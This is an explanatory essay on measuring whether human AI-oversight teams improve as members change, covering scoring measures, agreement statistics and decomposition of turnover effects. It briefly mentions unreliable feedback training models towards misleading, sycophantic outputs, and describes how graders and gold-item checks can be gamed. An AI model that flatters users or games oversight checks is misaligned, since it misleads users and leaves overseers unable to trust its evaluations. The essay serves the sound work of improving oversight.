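# Measuring whether human oversight teams improve when their membership keeps changing

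## What would it mean for an oversight team to improve?

An oversight team is a group of people who label, grade, audit or attack an AI system's outputs to judge or improve the system's quality and safety. AI laboratories use these teams to produce training data, test models, and check the automated graders that now do some of this work. A reviewer is any team member who makes judgements.

Errors in these judgements can pass into the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people indicate which outputs are better and training shifts the model towards similar ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, that unreliable feedback can reward outputs that merely look good, including misleading and sycophantic ones. A laboratory therefore has good reason to ask whether its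 reviewers are getting better, but this is hard to tell because the people being scored often change from one quarter to the next.

### Who the reviewers are and what they produce

Preference annotators rate or compare a model's responses, and developers train the model on their ratings and written critiques. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and critique the answers, checking among other things that they are not too sycophantic. Other contractors review the annotators' work. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, some projects have more than 10,000 contractors.

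Jain and colleagues recruited fact-checking raters through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each rater saw a sentence from a response by Google's Gemini model, researched it on the web and chose a verdict such as "accurate", "unsupported" or "disputed". The researchers then compared the verdict with a label that higher-quality raters had already supplied. An item whose correct label has been independently established is called a gold item.

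Auditors of automated judges check the work of a language model that grades other AI systems. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how this works at Meta, where the judge grades conversations between businesses' AI agents and their customers. A human reviewer and the judge label each sampled conversation separately. If they agree, the label stands; otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of those decisions. The process yields corrected labels, new gold items and an estimate of how far Meta can trust the judge.

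Red teams try to make a model give dangerous instructions, leak private data or break its own rules. They write prompts or build scenarios to do this, and they give developers a record of the attacks that worked.

### Teams that changed within months

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who labelled data for its chatbot Grok, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The team had added about 700 people since February. On a Thursday night xAI asked its annotators to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine by the next morning, and more than 200 completed them. In dismissal emails sent on Friday night, xAI said it no longer needed most of its generalists and wanted more specialists. It had publicly promised to increase its number of specialists tenfold. Both the Entrepreneur article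 and Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) take their figures for the cuts from Business Insider. When asked for comment, xAI pointed to its promise about specialists.

The team kept changing. From the start of 2026, xAI recruited accountants, scientists and comedians, but by June it had paused that hiring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Within a week the team, which by then included hundreds of experts, also had a new head, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

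Any comparison between two dates sorts reviewers into stayers, who are present at both, joiners, present only at the later date, and leavers, present only at the earlier one. xAI's team had about 800 members in February 2025 and 1,000 just after the cuts. Assuming nobody else left in between, if all 500 dismissals fell on recent recruits, the remaining team consisted of 800 stayers and 200 joiners. If all 500 fell on the older staff, it consisted of 300 stayers and 700 joiners. Joiners could have made up anything from 20% to 70% of the team, and the published figures do not narrow the range. Someone who arrived in March and was dismissed in September belongs to none of the three groups, even though they may have labelled data for six months.

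In May 2026, Meta told 7,000 employees that they would move into new AI groups, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). The following month, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described the anger in a 6,500-person unit where the company had drafted engineers to label data. A week later, Meta reversed course and said it would "defer to each individual's choice", according to a memo cited in The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). Letting employees choose also affects who the reviewers are. Without anyone having learned anything, the unit's average performance could rise if the people who resented labelling left, or fall if the best engineers did.

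Some turnover probably happens because of who takes the work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals dealing with layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees facing a hard job market. Many of them would presumably leave for a permanent post.

### Four meanings of "the team improved"

In the plainest sense, an oversight team improves when the same people judge better than they did before. A reviewer who has checked several hundred answers may notice an invented citation that they would have missed in their first week. If the team improved this way, the money spent on training and practice is having an effect, and experienced reviewers are worth keeping because replacements would have to start again. But reviewers can also improve by trying harder. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies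 told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. Such a person could improve overnight by starting to care, without any training.

A team can also improve because the organisation hired better people or kept the better ones. This is a composition effect, in which the team's average changes because of who is on the team or how they share the work, while no one's skill changes. Luo and Gao report that tests on gold items every two weeks at Meta led to more than 70 reallocations of reviewers. Gains of this kind are relevant to decisions about recruitment tests, pay, retention and task assignment, but they don't support a training budget.

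Sometimes the improvement lies in the organisation's guidelines, training and routines. When a reviewer and the automated judge disagree at Meta, the cause may be a careless label, a flaw in the judge or an ambiguous instruction. Rewriting an ambiguous instruction helps newcomers from their first day. A laboratory that finds it is improving this way should pay people to write guidelines and teach them. It can also tolerate more turnover, because part of what the team knows stays behind when members leave. However, a guideline revision may change which answers count as correct instead of explaining the existing standard more clearly. If the correct labels for old items change, scores from before and after the revision no longer measure the same thing.

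The last possibility is that people and their tools together now produce better results. For one of Meta's business agents, human reviewers working alone judged correctly 67.9% of the time whether the agent had completed the customer's task. The automated judge was correct 75.6% of the time, and the combined workflow 82.1%. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals for these figures. Software doesn't account for the whole gain, because the combined workflow also sends disputed cases to a stronger human reviewer. A result like this can inform decisions about buying software and designing the workflow. To learn whether the reviewers themselves had changed, Meta would need their unassisted scores, meaning their scores on work done without their usual AI help.

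Reviewers may also use tools that nobody gave them. The contractors who spoke to Cox described a strict ban on using AI in their work, and two of them knew of people who had lost their jobs for breaking it. Until a reviewer is caught, the chatbot's contribution is counted as the reviewer's skill. When the reviewer is dismissed, the team loses both the person and the tool. Its score could then fall, because AI can be more accurate than a human reviewer. In the Google DeepMind study, an AI rater reached 87.7% accuracy, while individual people averaged 75.1%. A lower score would not make the ban a mistake, since a client that pays for human judgement gains little from a second copy of a machine's.

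These causes tend to occur together. Luo and Gao followed human reviewers and the automated judge for four and a half months. Both improved, but during that time Meta also revised guidelines, released new versions of the judge, trained raters and changed the audit samples. Luo and Gao state that nothing in the series separates the effects of these changes.

### Easier work and a changed measure

A score can rise without any of these improvements, for example because the work gets easier. That is a form of task drift, a change over time in the items, their difficulty, the frequency of defects or the rules for judging them. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the majority verdict of several human raters was right on 80.6% of all 1,918 sentences, but on 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the AI rater had least confidence. By subtraction, it was right on about 82% of the rest. A manager who gave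 this group the 280 hard sentences in spring and the others in autumn would see a gain of almost eleven points from the same people with the same skill.

Drift can also lower a score. Suppose a laboratory lets an AI rater handle the items it rates with high confidence and sends people only the rest, as Jain and colleagues propose. The reviewers' score would probably drop in the month the system started, because they would no longer get the easy items.

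A team's accuracy can change with the defect rate, even if each item is as hard to judge as before. Someone who approves everything is right 90% of the time when one item in ten is defective, and 95% of the time when one in twenty is.

Changing how accuracy is measured can have the same effect even when the work doesn't change. Scoring the majority verdict gave 80.6% accuracy, while scoring each rater's answer separately gave 75.1% on the same ratings. Jain and colleagues also treated "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", and counted "can't confidently assess" as an error. If they had started excluding those abstentions in a later round, accuracy would have risen even if every rating had stayed the same.

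### Tenure, cohort and calendar date

Separating these causes requires tracking tenure, cohort and calendar date. Tenure is how long a reviewer has done the work, and a cohort is a set of reviewers who started in the same period. The calendar date matters because new guidelines, new tools and easier items affect everyone working on that date.

Suppose Ana starts in January and leaves at the end of April, Ben starts in March, and Chloe starts in May. The numbers show which month of service each reviewer is in.

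| Reviewer | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Ben | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe | – | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |

Between April and June, Ben is a stayer, Chloe a joiner and Ana a leaver. By June, Ben has gained two months of experience and half the team is new. The team's average tenure is three months on both dates, so a manager who looked only at that average would conclude that experience had not changed.

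Suppose Ben scores higher in June than in April. The reason may be practice or a guideline that came out in May. Comparing Ben with Chloe in June rules out the guideline as the cause of any difference, since both have it, but they belong to different cohorts, and the laboratory may have used a harder entrance test in May than in March. Comparing Ben in June with Ana in April holds tenure at four months, but the cohort and the date both differ. Collecting scores on more dates for the same three people would not solve this, because a reviewer's starting month and tenure together determine the calendar month.

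Tenure in months can also be a poor measure of experience when people work irregularly. In the first round of the Google DeepMind study, 475 participants rated 42 sentences each, in sessions of an hour or two. A participant might belong to the pool for half a year and do less fact-checking than a full-time rater does in a week. For such people, the number of items completed is a better measure.

### When a change of members is a real gain

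For a laboratory that cares only about the total quality of its team's work, gains from changing who is on the team count as improvement. If xAI's specialists label financial questions more accurately than the generalists they replaced, Grok learns from better data even if no individual improved. But the laboratory has to count quality across all its projects. Moving the best reviewers onto the project that management measures will raise that project's score but may lower another's by as much, whereas matching people to the tasks they do well can raise both.

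A laboratory that mistakes gains from recruitment for learning will renew a training course that did nothing and expect the score to keep rising after recruitment stops. After xAI paused its specialist hiring in June 2026, new specialists could no longer improve the team, but those who stayed could still improve with practice. The opposite error can occur in a fast-growing team. Every reviewer may be getting better while a steady supply of beginners keeps the average flat, and a manager who sees only the average may cancel training that works.

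## How should reviewers' judgements be scored?

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of gold items that a reviewer labels correctly. Accuracy treats missing a defect and flagging a sound item as the same mistake, so it can change a great deal when a reviewer merely becomes stricter or more lenient. Two rates measure the two mistakes separately. The hit rate is the share of real defects that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag.

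### Why both rates are needed

A hit rate alone can make a poor judge look excellent. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people and AI models sorted portraits into real photographs and AI-generated images. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of the generated portraits, while people recognised 84.7%. But the model also mislabelled 68.2% of the real photographs as AI-generated, compared with 14.3% for people. Some newer models in the same test told the two apart better than young adults could. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that scoring only hits "rewards suspicion". It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors.

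Precision, the share of flagged items that are defective, has a different weakness, because it ignores defects that nobody flagged. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled speakers' attributes in multilingual text. When an expert rechecked some of the routine work, precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but the hit rate was often only about 0.5. The expert rechecked items on which people and a language model had disagreed, so the annotators probably missed a smaller share across the whole collection.

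### A stricter guideline, worked through

Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of defects and 20% of sound items. The laboratory then tells reviewers to flag anything doubtful, without changing which labels count as correct. The reviewer now flags 90% of defects and 35% of sound items. In a batch of 1,000 items with 50 defects, the reviewer catches 45 defects instead of 40 but wrongly flags about 330 sound items instead of 190, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 66%.

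| Share of items that are defective | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| 20% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 39% |
| 5% | 80% | 66% | 17% | 12% |

Accuracy is an average of the hit rate and the share of sound items the reviewer passes, weighted by how common each type of item is. As defects become rarer, accuracy moves towards the share of sound items passed, which is 65% under the new guideline. Under the old guideline, accuracy stays at 80% only because the reviewer judges both types equally well. Precision falls in both columns because a growing share of the flagged items are sound. If the AI system under review improves and produces fewer defects, its reviewers' precision will drop even though they judge as before.

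Net detection rate, also called Youden's J, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flags at random, and it doesn't depend on how common defects are. In the example it falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

Luo and Gao chose this measure at Meta partly because it links the flags to the true defect rate:

expected share flagged = false-alarm rate + net detection rate × true defect rate

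If the net detection rate is 0.55 and the reviewers' error rates stay the same, a ten-point fall in the true defect rate lowers the flag rate by only 5.5 points. An analyst can divide the observed change by 0.55 to recover the true change, but this also magnifies random noise.

The other common measure, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a defect, and that the reviewer flags everything above a personal threshold. The evidence from sound items and from defective items follows two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations:

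d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it. A second quantity, the criterion, gives the position of the threshold:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A criterion of zero is neutral, and a negative one means the reviewer flags readily. d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 before the new guideline and 1.28 + 0.39 = 1.67 afterwards, so the reviewer discriminates about as well as before. The criterion moves from 0 to −0.45, so the reviewer flags more.

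Net detection rate still falls because, for a given d′, it is highest at a neutral threshold. If a reviewer's d′ stayed at exactly 1.68 while their false alarms rose to 35%, they would catch 90.3% of defects, and their net detection rate would also be 0.55.

Whether the guideline was a good idea depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, which neither measure includes. The guideline led to five extra catches and about 140 extra false alarms, or about 28 false alarms for each extra catch. A laboratory screening for instructions to build a weapon might gladly accept that ratio.

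It is best to report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate alongside any summary of them. A reviewer with 60% hits and 5% false alarms has the same net detection rate as one with 90% hits and 35% false alarms, but a higher d′ (1.90 versus 1.67). When 5% of items are defective, the first reviewer is 93% accurate and the second is 66% accurate.

Small gold sets cause a further problem because a reviewer may catch every defect, which makes z, and therefore d′, infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of defects. A perfect score on four defects then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, while a perfect score on twenty becomes 98%. A reviewer's d′ could therefore rise simply because a later test was longer, so the tests being compared should contain the same numbers of defective and sound items.

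Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, used d′ to check whether training had made people more skilled or only more suspicious. After earlier courses, people had often spotted more fakes but also rejected more real images. In this study, 32 US government analysts judged 40 images as real or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute lesson, and judged 40 more, with half the group seeing the two sets in the opposite order. Their d′ rose by 0.36, and a small shift towards calling images AI-generated was not statistically significant.

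The paper's headline 9-point gain in accuracy is the difference between the gains of the two groups, one of which improved by about 10 points and the other by 1. That difference mostly reflects which set of images was harder. Averaging the two groups gives a gain of between five and six points, with gains of about eight points on generated images and three on real ones.

### Agreement with other reviewers

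Gold labels are expensive, so many projects measure how often reviewers agree with each other. Percentage agreement is misleading when nearly every item is sound, because two people who approve almost everything will almost always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their current rates. Suppose each flags 5 of 100 items, with only one in common. They agree on 92 items, but chance would give 90.5, so kappa is only 0.16. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern among three language models grading answers. In one category, the models answered "false" almost every time and so agreed often, but kappa was low because they did not agree on the exceptions.

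Some researchers think kappa understates agreement when most items get the same label. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) therefore adds an adjusted kappa, which for two labels equals twice the observed agreement minus one. The two reviewers above would score 0.84 on it, although they agreed on only one of the nine items that either of them flagged. Their ordinary kappa of 0.16 is more useful for a team whose job is to find rare defects.

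Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It suits a changing team because it accepts any number of reviewers and doesn't require all of them to label every item. It can also count some disagreements as more serious than others. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) used kappa for pairs of annotators who judged chatbot responses, and alpha once they had combined four labels per item. They caution that a single agreement figure cannot show which items people disagree about, or how.

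None of these measures tests whether the labels are correct. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) concluded from a study of word meanings that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Agreement can even rise while correctness falls. Suppose 10% of items are defective, and two reviewers each catch 70% of defects and wrongly flag 10% of sound items, making their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.24. Both then start flagging every answer that lacks a citation, which catches 50% of defects and wrongly flags 20% of sound items. Their kappa rises to 1, while each reviewer's net detection rate falls from 0.60 to 0.30.

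Conversely, Luo and Gao point out that agreement may fall as quality improves, if reviewers who used to approve nearly everything begin to find defects.

AI assistance can raise agreement too. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to label themes in quotes from community conversations, with five people labelling each quote. Without help, all five chose 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the interface highlighted those suggestions in advance, all five chose 38% of them. A laboratory could therefore raise its agreement scores by installing a tool, without training its reviewers. The result doesn't show that quality fell, because the task is subjective and the suggestions may sometimes have been better than the workers' own ideas.

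### Agreement with one's own earlier labels

Having reviewers label the same items twice measures the noise in their judgements. If each item has only two possible labels and the correct one has not changed, every changed answer was wrong in one of the two rounds. A reviewer who changes 20% of their answers can therefore average at most 90% accuracy across both rounds.

Reviewers who agree with their own earlier judgements may still be wrong, because they can repeat the same mistake. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports on a single annotator who marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents and agreed with earlier decisions on repeated phrases more than 99% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that the annotator applied the rules consistently, but not that a second person would have applied them the same way. It also treats the figure as an upper limit, because repeated phrases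 are the easiest to mark consistently.

A reviewer who never changes an answer has not learned to correct any, so perfect self-agreement would be a bad sign in a study of improvement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label techniques of social influence in 30 dialogues, then in about 175 others, then in the first 30 again. Agreement (alpha) between each person's first and second attempts averaged 0.44, so they changed many labels. Agreement between different people went from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not a statistically significant change. Without gold labels, the study could not determine whether people had corrected mistakes or made new ones. With gold labels, one could count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

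Repeating items can bias the results because, for example, the reviewer may remember their first answer. To reduce such biases, Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes checking whether a person's comparisons are consistent with each other. Someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A laboratory that collects preferences between model outputs could run this check without showing anyone the same pair twice.

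### Estimating error rates without gold labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answer. Their method needs several people to label the same items. For items that are either defective or sound, it works like this:

1. Give every item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
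2. Treat those labels as true, and calculate the overall defect rate and each reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item is defective, given who flagged it and who did not.
4. Recalculate the rates from the probabilities. An item with a 10% chance of being defective counts as one tenth of a defect and nine tenths of a sound item.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

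Suppose current estimates are that 10% of items are defective, that Ana flags 90% of defective items and 5% of sound ones, and that Ben and Chloe each flag 60% of defective items and 20% of sound ones. Ben and Chloe flag an item and Ana approves it. The chance that an item is defective and gets these judgements is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0036. The chance that it is sound and gets them is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0342. The probability that this item is defective is therefore 0.0036 ÷ (0.0036 + 0.0342), or about 10%. A majority vote would have classed it as defective, but this method gives more weight to Ana's approval because she has been more reliable. In the next round, the item will count mostly as a false alarm by Ben and Chloe.

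Two reviewers are too few to fit the model, because their answers give only three independent proportions and the model has five unknowns (the defect rate and two error rates for each reviewer). With three reviewers, there are seven proportions and seven unknowns. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when several annotators label the same items and seem to have different biases.

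*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two assumptions behind this method. The first is that each annotator behaves the same way throughout. Pooling six months of labels would average Ben's weak January with his strong June and hide his improvement, so a laboratory would have to estimate his error rates separately for each period.

The other assumption is that, once the true label is fixed, reviewers make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose the same trainer taught Ben and Chloe to accept invented citations, while Ana learned elsewhere to flag them. If such citations appear often, the method may rate the answers as sound and Ana's flags as false alarms. Adding more reviewers trained on the same course would increase its confidence in that result. The labels contain no information that could correct the error, because a shared bias and a shared correct belief produce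 the same pattern of votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect of correlated errors in nine language models from seven model families. The models classified how pairs of sentences relate, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are therefore worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same ability would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method reached 70.7% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Dawid–Skene did slightly better than the vote on one of the other datasets, but never came close to the accuracy expected from independent judges.

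People did better in Kohli's study, where ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable members of a crowd. Reviewers who share an office, a guideline and a trainer could well make more of the same mistakes.

Reviewers may agree because a label is correct or because they share a bias. *JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control method that updates the probability of each explanation as new judgements arrive. To tell the two apart, the method presumably still needs some judgements from people or models without the bias.

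### Faults in the gold labels

Gold labels can be wrong, and when defects are rare, a few wrong labels distort reviewers' scores a lot. Suppose a gold set of 1,000 items contains 50 real defects, and its makers missed 10 of them and labelled 19 sound items as defective. About 97% of the labels are right, but only 40 of the 59 items labelled defective are real defects. A reviewer who made no mistakes would therefore score a hit rate of 68%, and a reviewer who learned to spot the defects the makers missed would lose points for flagging them.

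The laboratory should recheck items whose gold labels reviewers dispute, along with a random sample of the items on which reviewer and label agree. Rechecking only the disputed items biases the score upwards, because each correction turns an apparent mistake into a success, while items on which the reviewer and the gold label are both wrong are never rechecked. Luo and Gao recommend keeping numbered versions of the reference labels and re-auditing them over time. If the laboratory also keeps reviewers' old answers, it can score January's and June's work against the same corrected labels.

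Reviewers may also learn which items are gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that a small pool of gold questions leads to repeats, which workers notice and flag. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who share information can identify gold questions because the supply is limited. In their experiment, workers spent more time on the questions they knew to be gold. They did not neglect the rest, and the overall quality of their work rose, but their gold scores would no longer have represented their ordinary work. In a team with high turnover, experienced members can pass on what they know about the test while teaching joiners the job. Joiners' scores would then rise quickly without a matching improvement in their reviewing.

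A laboratory can hide gold items among ordinary work, keep the pool large and retire items after a few uses. It can also compare scores on new and old gold items, since a reviewer who does much better on the old ones has probably seen them before. Gold items are harder to choose for preference tasks, because people may reasonably prefer different answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes questions with highly certain answers. These catch careless reviewers, but many will be so easy that good and excellent reviewers score about the same.

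If independent auditors pick their sample after the reviewers have submitted their work, the reviewers can't recognise the audited items and take extra care over them. The sample has to include approved items as well as flagged ones, or the auditors will find false alarms but no misses.

The audit also needs people from outside the team, because a team that makes its own gold labels is partly marking its own work. If three reviewers set the correct label by majority vote and two of them disagree, the third reviewer's answer is correct by definition. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) compared each person's video annotations with a six-person consensus that included that person. They warn that this probably inflated the scores, and treat the comparison as descriptive only. Leaving the reviewer's own label out of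 the consensus removes the direct circularity, but the consensus still reflects habits that colleagues share. Gold labels written by the spring team will also favour its stayers over joiners who learned different conventions elsewhere.

AI suggestions can contaminate gold labels in the same way. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's F1, which combines precision and hit rate, was 0.47 when scored against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score of a reviewer who copied GPT-4 would have risen by about as much. The people who write gold labels should therefore record their own judgement before they see any model's answer or the label given by the reviewer under test.

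Very high agreement with the auditors can be a warning sign. Late in Meta's production audit, reviewers' labels began to match the reference every time, and Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' score from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

### Accuracy bought with time

A reviewer can often make fewer mistakes by working more slowly. Suppose 5% of items are defective, and a reviewer who spends four minutes on each item catches 80% of the defects. The reviewer then slows to six minutes and catches 90%. Their hit rate has risen, but they now check 10 items an hour instead of 15, so the laboratory gets 0.45 catches for each hour it pays for instead of 0.6. The reviewer may also be no more skilled than before.

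Markiewicz and colleagues define competence so that it increases when someone does better work or does equally good work faster. Their annotators took an average of 6.56 minutes per dialogue in the first round and 5.86 minutes when they labelled the same dialogues again. The faster pace counts as learning only if quality did not fall, which is hard to establish without gold labels. The annotators may also have been faster because they already knew the dialogues.

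Tools also change the time per item. Gutiérrez and colleagues found that AI suggestions cut the average time to annotate a video by 23%, but the crowdworkers in an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues worked no faster with suggestions than without.

To compare reviewers fairly, the laboratory should give them the same time limit on both dates, or test them at several limits and compare the resulting curves. If it can do neither, it should at least report time per item alongside the hit and false-alarm rates. Logged times need some cleaning, because a gap between two submissions may mean that the item was difficult or that the reviewer took a break. Markiewicz and colleagues discarded times under one minute or over twenty minutes.

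## How much of a change in the average comes from who joined and who left?

Economists face the same problem when they study an industry, because its average productivity rises when existing firms improve, weak firms close or strong firms open. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) divides the change in the average among surviving, entering and exiting firms. The formula works for any weighted average, including a team's accuracy.

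### Stayers, joiners and leavers

On the earlier date the team consists of stayers and leavers, so its average is the stayers' score, adjusted for how far the leavers differ from them:

earlier average = stayers' score + leavers' share of the work × (leavers' score − stayers' score)

On the later date it consists of stayers and joiners:

later average = stayers' score + joiners' share of the work × (joiners' score − stayers' score)

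Subtracting the first line from the second gives the split:

change in average = stayers' change + joiners' share × (joiners − stayers, later period) + leavers' share × (stayers − leavers, earlier period)

The order inside the last bracket is reversed because losing people who scored below the stayers raises the average.

Take a team of ten equally busy reviewers, four of whom leave and are succeeded by four others.

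| | Share of the work | Earlier accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six stayers | 60% | 80% | 79% |
| Four leavers | 40% (earlier) | 65% | – |
| Four joiners | 40% (later) | – | 85% |
| Whole team | 100% | 74.0% | 81.4% |

The average rises by 7.4 points. The six reviewers who stayed contribute −1.0, because their own average fell from 80 to 79. The joiners contribute 0.4 × (85 − 79) = +2.4, and the leavers contribute 0.4 × (80 − 65) = +6.0. Most of the gain therefore comes from the departure of four weak reviewers.

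A growing team's average can easily fall even when every existing member improves. Suppose each of ten reviewers improves from 80% to 84%, while the laboratory hires ten beginners who score 70% and do half the work. The average falls from 80% to 77%, with the stayers contributing +4 points and the joiners 0.5 × (70 − 84) = −7 points.

The split is exact arithmetic, but any errors in the scores carry through to its results. If each of the six stayers in the first example took a fresh 50-item test on each date, the standard error of the change in their average would be about 3.3 points. A one-point fall would therefore be very weak evidence that the stayers had got worse. To reduce the standard error to half a point, the laboratory would need more than 2,000 gold items per stayer on each date.

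The result also depends on the length of the interval. Suppose all ten members of a team score 80% in January. In February five of them leave and are replaced by five beginners who score 60%. By December the beginners have reached 80%. Splitting the change between January and December gives zero for all three groups. Splitting it month by month gives a loss of 10 points from joiners in February, then a gain of 10 points from stayers, because anyone hired in February counts as a stayer from then on. Only the monthly split shows how much turnover lowered the average and how much the newcomers' learning raised it.

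Melitz and Polanec interpret the stayers' part as the change that would have occurred if nobody had joined or left. That is true only if the arrivals and departures did not affect the stayers. The six stayers may have lost a point because they spent their afternoons teaching the joiners, and the formula would then count this effect of recruitment as a decline in the stayers' skill. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) shows that this kind of split, which biologists, demographers and economists each developed under their own names, follows from the rule for the change in a product. He notes that the algebra only describes the change, and that an analyst must add assumptions about what would have happened otherwise to say what caused it.

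### Changed skill and changed workloads

The stayers' part can itself mix two things. If accurate reviewers take on more of the work, the average rises even if nobody's accuracy does. Melitz and Polanec separate the two with a formula that the economists Olley and Pakes published in 1996:

weighted average = simple average + sum over people of (own share of the work − average share) × (own score − simple average)

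The sum is the Olley–Pakes covariance. It is positive when the better reviewers do more of the work, negative when they do less, and zero when everyone is equally busy. Each stayer's share is a percentage of the work that stayers do, so the stayers' shares add up to 100%.

Suppose three of the six stayers began at 90% accuracy and three at 70%, and each lost one point. On the later date, the laboratory gives the stronger three 70% of the stayers' items, up from half. The stayers' simple average falls from 80% to 79%, but the covariance rises from 0 to 4 points, so their weighted average rises to 83%. Their contribution is now +3, made up of −1 for skill and +4 for workloads. The reallocations that Luo and Gao report at Meta would be counted in the workload term.

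The joiners' contribution also falls, from +2.4 to 0.4 × (85 − 83) = +0.8, although the joiners work exactly as before. It falls because the formula compares them with the stayers, who score higher as the laboratory now deploys them.

Workloads can shift without any decision by a manager. On a crowdsourcing project where people take as many items as they like, the fastest workers may also be the least careful. If they speed up, the covariance falls and so does the average.

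In Slovenian manufacturing, labour productivity rose by about 50 points on a logarithmic scale between 1995 and 2000. Melitz and Polanec attribute about 12 of those points to employment shifting among surviving firms towards the more productive ones, which was 27% of the surviving firms' contribution. The figure was 36% when they repeated the calculation on an ordinary scale, so the size of the workload part depends partly on the scale used.

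Each reviewer's weight is their share of the defective items when the measure is the hit rate, and their share of the sound items when it is the false-alarm rate. The formula cannot split a team's d′ exactly, because d′ calculated from pooled hits and false alarms is not an average of the members' own values. A laboratory can instead split the two rates and then calculate d′ separately for stayers, joiners and leavers.

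### Why the choice of reference changes the answer

Older methods compare all three groups with a single reference level. Griliches and Regev used the midpoint between the team's earlier and later averages (in their case, an industry's), while Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan used the earlier average. Applied to the ten reviewers, the methods agree on the total but not on its parts:

| Method | Reference level | Stayers | Joiners | Leavers |
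|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitz and Polanec | Stayers on the same date | −1.0 | +2.4 | +6.0 |
| Griliches and Regev | 77.7% | −0.6 | +2.9 | +5.1 |
| Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan | 74.0% | −0.6 | +4.4 | +3.6 |

Melitz and Polanec argue that using a single reference level gives joiners credit for progress that everyone made. If a new guideline raises all ten reviewers from 70% to 80%, and equally good people replace four of them, turnover has no effect on the average. Melitz and Polanec's method therefore assigns all 10 points of the increase to the stayers, whereas the method of Foster and colleagues assigns 6 to the stayers and 4 to the joiners.

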